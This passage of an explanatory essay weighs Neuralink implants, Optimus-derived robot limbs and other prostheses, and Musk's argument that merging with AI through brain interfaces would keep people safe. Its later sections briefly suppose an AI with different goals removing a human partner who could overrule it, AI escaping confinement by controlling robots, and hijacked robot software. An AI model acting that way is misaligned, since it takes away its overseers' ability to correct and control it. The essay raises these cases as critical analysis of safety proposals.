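Nerve signals are faint, so surgeons often use muscle to amplify them. In one method, described in The Scientist, researchers attach small muscle grafts to the cut nerves. The nerves grow into the grafts, which contract when the person tries to move the missing fingers, and electrodes pick up the much stronger muscle signal. Max Ortiz Catalán's team in Sweden went further with a man whose arm ended above the elbow, where few muscles remain but a prosthesis has to replace many joints. The surgeons split his nerves into bundles to create more muscle signals, and he learned to control every finger of a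 robotic hand, Scientific American reports. ScienceBlog's *Technology lets amputees control robotic arm with their mind* describes a University of Minnesota system that reads an amputee's nerve signals directly in the arm.

The most relevant work on legs is a bionic knee that Hugh Herr's group at MIT described in *Science* in July 2025. Surgeons reconnected pairs of opposing muscles in the thigh, so that when one contracts it stretches the other and the person can feel where the missing joint would be. They also fixed a titanium rod into the thigh bone to carry the person's weight and the wires from the muscles. The two people who received the whole system bent the knee to requested angles, climbed stairs and stepped over obstacles better than eight people who had only the muscle surgery and seven who had neither. They also felt more strongly that the leg was part of their body. The sample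 is tiny, but this knee already offers much of what Musk has promised amputees, including some natural sensation, without a brain implant.

Bone anchoring uses a rod that leaves a permanent opening in the skin, which can become infected. Amputee Store, a retailer, cites the bioengineer Cindy Chestek as saying that, apart from that risk, the benefits of bone anchoring outweigh its drawbacks. An Optimus-derived limb would also need a socket or a rod, so choosing Neuralink would add the risks of brain surgery to those of attachment.

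Some amputees could still benefit from a brain implant. If an accident has torn the limb's nerves out of the spinal cord, no commands reach the stump for a prosthesis to detect. A person who has lost all four limbs at the shoulder and hip has few muscles left for controlling prostheses.

The case for an implant is strongest for people with high spinal injuries. Lawton told Barrow Neurological Institute that surgeons used to stabilise such patients' necks and send them to rehabilitation, and "that was the end". Some of these patients have an alternative, though. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes people using a wearable sensor to pick up faint muscle activity in paralysed limbs and control a mobile robot at home. The sensor works only for people who have some muscle activity left, but they can try it without an operation.

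### Optimus in late 2026

Tesla increased production of Optimus roughly tenfold in the months before September 2026, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Tangermann reports that output had reached several hundred robots a week, but most stayed inside Tesla for testing and data collection. On Tesla's earnings call in October, Musk said deliveries to other companies would begin around the end of 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He repeated the forecast in December without saying how many robots Tesla would make (Hale 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). The first customers are meant to be companies with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs, so a paralysed person at home will probably wait longer.

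The hands are the main hardware problem. Musk said on the call that fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that a robot can't heal the way skin does. Tesla also has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use, because someone who depends on an Optimus to eat needs it to work every day.

The robot's AI is also behind. Tesla's cars collect driving data from customers, but the company has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". More data may not be enough. Tangermann writes that Tesla already has hundreds of thousands of hours of it, and that the robots can still take days to learn basic tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, describes how one robot's fall at a public event raised doubts about its autonomy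 because it lifted its hands to its head as it toppled, much like a remote operator taking off a headset.

Optimus's lack of skill is a bigger problem for Musk's proposals than an ordinary product delay would be, because shared autonomy gets around the implant's low bit rate only if the robot is skilled enough to carry out a short instruction. Supporters have suggested that implant users could help train it, but an able-bodied worker in a motion-capture suit can demonstrate a task faster and in much more detail, so Tesla has little reason to wait for them. A better reply is that the robot doesn't need to be fast, since a paralysed person might happily wait five minutes for a drink rather than call someone. Neuralink could also use another company's robot, because the implant doesn't depend on Optimus.

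Amputees would face a further problem because Optimus's parts are built to work as part of a whole robot. The 2022 prototype weighed 73 kilograms and carried a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery in its torso. Tesla said brisk walking used about 500 watts, so a full charge would last at most 4.6 hours. An arm or leg removed from the robot would lose that power supply. In Tesla's newer design, motors in the forearm move the fingers by pulling tendons, so someone who has lost only a hand would have no room for the motors.

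Weight is another difficulty. Holding a 5-kilogram bag 60 centimetres from the shoulder produces a torque of about 29 newton-metres, not counting the arm's own weight. Optimus can lean back and pass that load through its metal frame to its feet, but a worn arm passes it to a socket pressing on skin or to a rod in the bone. The robot's balance software also relies on sensors in all its joints, whereas a robotic leg attached to a person would have to respond to a hip and trunk that have none.

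Conley's wheelchair-mounted arm avoids most of these problems. For an amputee, Tesla would have to design a lighter limb and a safe way to join it to the body, and Optimus provides neither. Tesla could still reuse the robot's motors, gears and chips, and making them by the million might lower the price of prosthetic limbs.

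## Whether a robot body would protect people from AI

Musk founded Neuralink because he thinks people must join closely with AI through fast brain interfaces to avoid falling behind it or being harmed by it. He made this argument several years before his remarks about Optimus limbs, and he does not appear to have ever offered a robot body as protection against AI. He has presented the limbs and the remotely controlled robot as medical technology, and sometimes as a source of "superpowers". Their link to AI safety is indirect at best, because controlling robots could help develop the implant he wants for joining people with AI.

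### The argument for merging

The fullest statement of the argument is in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay by the blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed Musk for it. Musk told Urban that AI would "surpass human intelligence by a lot". After that, either a small group might monopolise it or people might lose control of it altogether. His case for brain interfaces runs roughly as follows:

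1. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
2. People take in information quickly, mostly through their eyes, but express it slowly, by talking or by moving two thumbs on a phone.
3. A fast enough brain interface would remove that limit, and the AI would then feel like part of the person's own mind.
4. People joined to AI in this way would keep their influence over the future, and the AI's aims would stay close to theirs.

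Musk said that if the link between people and AI is slow, the AI remains "other", and the more separate it is, "the more likely it is to turn on us". People who don't merge with AI might end up like house cats, which he called a good outcome. Urban adds the political argument that if millions of people each control a little of the world's AI power, they can keep one another in check.

Musk has repeatedly said that people risk falling behind AI, and he often points to how slowly they communicate. "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," he said at a 2019 Neuralink presentation covered by Verdict. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he suggested that an AI might get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence. In June 2026, Jin reports, he again complained that speech and typing lag far behind vision. He made the argument most recently in a September 2026 interview with Chinese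 state television. According to 凤凰网's news report *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), Musk said that human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second while computers exchange trillions. He said that anything that speeds up human communication would improve alignment, meaning how closely an AI's goals match what people want. He also admitted that current implants are far too slow.

The conclusion contains two easily confused promises, that people will stay influential and that an AI's aims will stay close to human ones. A better interface might partly achieve the first by making people more capable. The second requires changing the AI, and it is much harder to see how a faster connection would do that.

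### Where Optimus comes in

Jin's July 2026 report covers the Optimus limbs and the slowness of human output as separate remarks, and the remark about output doesn't involve a robot.

Urban's essay describes something close to whole-robot control. In it, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf imagines American football players staying on the sidelines while they play, see and hear through artificial bodies. Cerf wants to prevent brain injuries, and the idea comes well before Urban turns to AI risk. The word "cyborg" probably makes robot bodies and protection from AI sound more closely related than they are. In 凤凰网's account of Musk's plan, it means a person who can process information fast enough to compete with AI, whereas the "cyborg body" Musk described in 2023 is a set of arms and legs.

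The best argument for a connection is that robots could fund the early stages of the merger. Urban expects brain control to begin with bionic limbs for disabled people and then spread to everyone, because the same technology could operate doors, cars and coffee makers. Musk told him that the date for healthy users would depend partly on "how well our devices work on people with disabilities". A robot arm that paralysed people use every day would give Neuralink safety data and a product to sell. It would also rely on output from the brain, which is the direction of communication Musk mainly complains about.

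This link is easy to overrate, though. A decoder can detect that someone wants to close their hand without detecting why. Progress on the robot could also reduce demand for a faster implant, because under shared autonomy a skilled Optimus needs only a short instruction. A customer whose robot can respond to "bring me some water" has little reason to want a megabit connection.

A robot body would still extend what its user can do. A paralysed woman with a capable Optimus could cook or take a job that requires hands, and in that sense she would be less likely to be left behind. But the robot wouldn't speed up her thinking or change the goals of AI systems elsewhere. An Optimus running its own software might also do the job without her.

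The robot could be a liability against a hostile AI. It runs on software and takes commands by radio, so an intruder who took over the software would control the body too. niplav points out in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that people who worry about AI often hope dangerous systems would at first be confined to computers, without access to robots or factories. Tesla's plan to build a million humanoids a year weakens that hope, whether or not anyone steers them with an implant.

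### Is bandwidth the problem?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain interfaces were unlikely to make people vastly more intelligent. He noted that the human retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a large visual system to make sense of them. Sending the brain more data wouldn't make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded most of the rest of the brain. By then they would have built a human-level AI, which could just as well run on a computer outside the skull.

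Bostrom also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant from ordinary screens and keyboards, at far less risk. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. That finding may not apply to the N1, whose threads sit near the brain's surface and only record brain activity.

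Musk can fairly answer that the retina is an input and his complaint is about output, but output has a similar difficulty. mdserruya argues in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, and that the internal organisation of the brain sets humans apart: "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." This is a strong objection to the idea that an implant would make people cleverer. It is weaker against the claim that people could direct AI better if they could express themselves faster, because someone with a clear plan does lose time typing it.

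When Urban asked Musk about the vast gap that would remain between human and computer thinking, Musk replied that a large increase in bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". By Musk's figures, a person communicating at 100 bits per second would need about 317 years to express what a computer sends in one second at a trillion bits per second. At a megabit per second, Neuralink's long-term aim, it would take about 12 days. That is much faster, but probably still very slow for an AI.

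### A faster link to an AI with different goals

niplav, who wrote in 2021 and disclaims any expertise in alignment, makes the most damaging objection. Nobody has explained what merging would consist of, and most versions turn out to be faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already correct an AI, rate its answers or inspect its workings. An implant might let them do it twice as fast, but the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast too. If no form of supervision yet makes a powerful AI safe, speeding up supervision won't make it safe either.

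Musk would presumably reply that people wouldn't supervise an AI they had merged with. He told Urban that it would relate to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives. People say that they are hungry, not that their limbic system is. niplav answers that the comparison fails because the limbic system is not a more intelligent agent with its own goals. An AI with different goals would have a reason to remove a human partner who could overrule it. Even an obedient AI might lose out to competitors that didn't have to wait for a human.

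Merging could also give an AI a way into the brain. The N1 only reads, so software at the other end can learn about its user but can't send signals back. Proposals to give the robot a sense of touch would change this by sending small pulses to the brain's touch area. The danger from this is probably slight, because such pulses fall far short of controlling someone's decisions. A two-way link to the whole brain would be riskier. Urban himself imagines a hacker changing someone's vote without their noticing, and *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by MIT, warns that careless use of AI in neural interfaces could "forfeit sovereignty over the mind".

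Some people who work on AI safety defend brain interfaces, but mostly for purposes more modest than merging with AI. Words may leave out much of what people feel, so an AI could also learn what they value from brain signals. A person who could follow an AI's reasoning in real time might notice a bad plan early. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised an estimate of the research's value by about half, but still preferred work on understanding the inside of AI models. *NeuroAI for AI safety* assesses seven ways neuroscience might help and calls for investment in neurotechnology.

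Burns's *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* explores whether interfaces could allow real-time oversight and faster intervention within five years. The gain in speed may be small for an able-bodied supervisor. A command takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, so an implant would save little time over a stop button. Noticing the problem takes much longer than pressing the button. Using brain signals to teach an AI about human values seems more promising, because a button can't do that.

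The same data could make AI more dangerous as well as safer. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* reports Michael Bain and Allan McCay's suggestion that neurotechnology will help scientists build better models of the brain, which AI researchers could then use. In any case, these proposals need recordings from people's brains, and a robot body would add nothing to them.

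### Would the merged person still be you?

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who has written about Musk's plan, asks whether a person who merged with AI would survive the merger. If not, the merger might preserve someone's influence over AI, but that someone would not be the person who agreed to it.

Whether a robot body would protect someone from AI depends on what makes them the same person over time. Schneider sets out several theories in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. One holds that a person is a pattern of memories and mental habits, which could in principle survive a move to silicon. Another holds that a person is their living brain, so replacing it would kill them. Some philosophers deny that there is a lasting self, which would mean that no one exists who could survive the move.

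Schneider tests the pattern theory with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but Jake is still lying in the scanner, as ill as before. The android has his memories and believes it is Jake, but they can't both be Jake. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern is not enough for survival, which may also require a continuous path through space and time.

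This argument is very effective against Musk's talk of copying a mind into an Optimus, which would leave the original person in the same situation. It doesn't affect the other robot proposals, because someone who steers a robot from a wheelchair keeps their whole brain, as does an amputee with a robotic leg.

The merger falls somewhere in between. Schneider accepts that chips could supplement the brain, but told TNW (2019) that in the radical merger Musk envisions "the human brain is diminished or destroyed". Musk's defenders can reply that he describes adding a layer, not removing tissue. Schneider's worry about gradual change is harder to dismiss. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines a person who adds a memory chip, then an internet connection, then further enhancements, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" If the AI layer eventually did nearly all the thinking, the human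 part might survive but decide very little.

### "Hey Neuralink"

In November 2026 Neuralink showed a man giving instructions by thought to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent was Grok, from Musk's company xAI, and the man was a participant in VOICE, Neuralink's trial for people who have lost the ability to speak. Губайловский explains in the Russian news report *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* that the man silently said "Hey Neuralink" and then a command, and Grok did the task on his computer. He also phoned his wife with a synthesised voice. The system can now detect from his brain activity when he wants to speak, but before, someone had to press a button to start and stop the decoding.

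Neuralink called this an early demonstration of how people will work with AI directly. It is an advance for someone who can't speak, but it isn't a merger in Musk's sense. A good test, suggested by Urban, is whether a person who gets an answer from their AI feels that they thought of it themselves. The VOICE participant gives Grok a task, and Grok carries it out separately, as it would for anyone who typed the same words. The implant replaces the keyboard or microphone, and nothing in the demonstration changes Grok's goals.

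The system's speed is also limited. Gubailovsky compares it with one from BrainGate, whose user Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, communicated at 56 words a minute and returned to full-time work. English carries roughly one bit per character, so at six characters a word, counting the space, Harrell's rate is about 5.6 bits per second. Ordinary conversation, at around 150 words a minute, carries about 15 bits per second. A decoder of silently spoken words can restore normal communication, but it is unlikely to be much faster than speech, which is the limit Musk wants to remove.

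The software that interprets signals from Noland Arbaugh's implant uses machine learning to work out where he wants a cursor to go. It doesn't add to his thinking, so Vance overstates what the implant does by writing that while other people use chat windows, Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

The Grok demonstration may be more relevant to Optimus than to merging. A participant who can silently tell an agent to do something on a computer could send a robot to the kitchen in the same way, if the robot were capable enough. He would then be using one new input device to operate two AI systems, which could be very useful to him without making either of them safer.

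### Whether there is time

Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said this was "not going to happen". By September 2025 Neuralink hoped to implant its device in a healthy person by 2030. Bloomberg called this a massive expansion, because companies in the field test their devices only on people whose conditions are severe enough to justify brain surgery.

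The delay matters because Musk said in 2017 that the merged interface must arrive before digital superintelligence gets too far ahead. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026 or 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. If both he and Neuralink are right about their dates, the first healthy volunteer will receive an implant at about the time AI overtakes humanity as a whole. If AI progresses more slowly, as some forecasters expect, there will be more time for his plan, but also for other ways of making AI safe.

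One volunteer would be far short of the "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" Musk spoke of. Neuralink had worked with a little over 30 participants by November 2026. That number would have to double 25 times to reach a billion, which would take until about 2051 at one doubling a year, or until 2039 at two a year. Automated surgery might speed up the growth, but regulators would still want many years of data on the implants' performance.

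Supporters could reply that a few merged people would be enough if they oversaw the most powerful AI systems. niplav concedes that interfaces might be very valuable if a company gave them only to organisations working on alignment. But this arrangement would contradict Urban's argument that safety comes from spreading AI power widely. It would concentrate that power in a small group, which is one of the dangers Musk wanted the merger to prevent.
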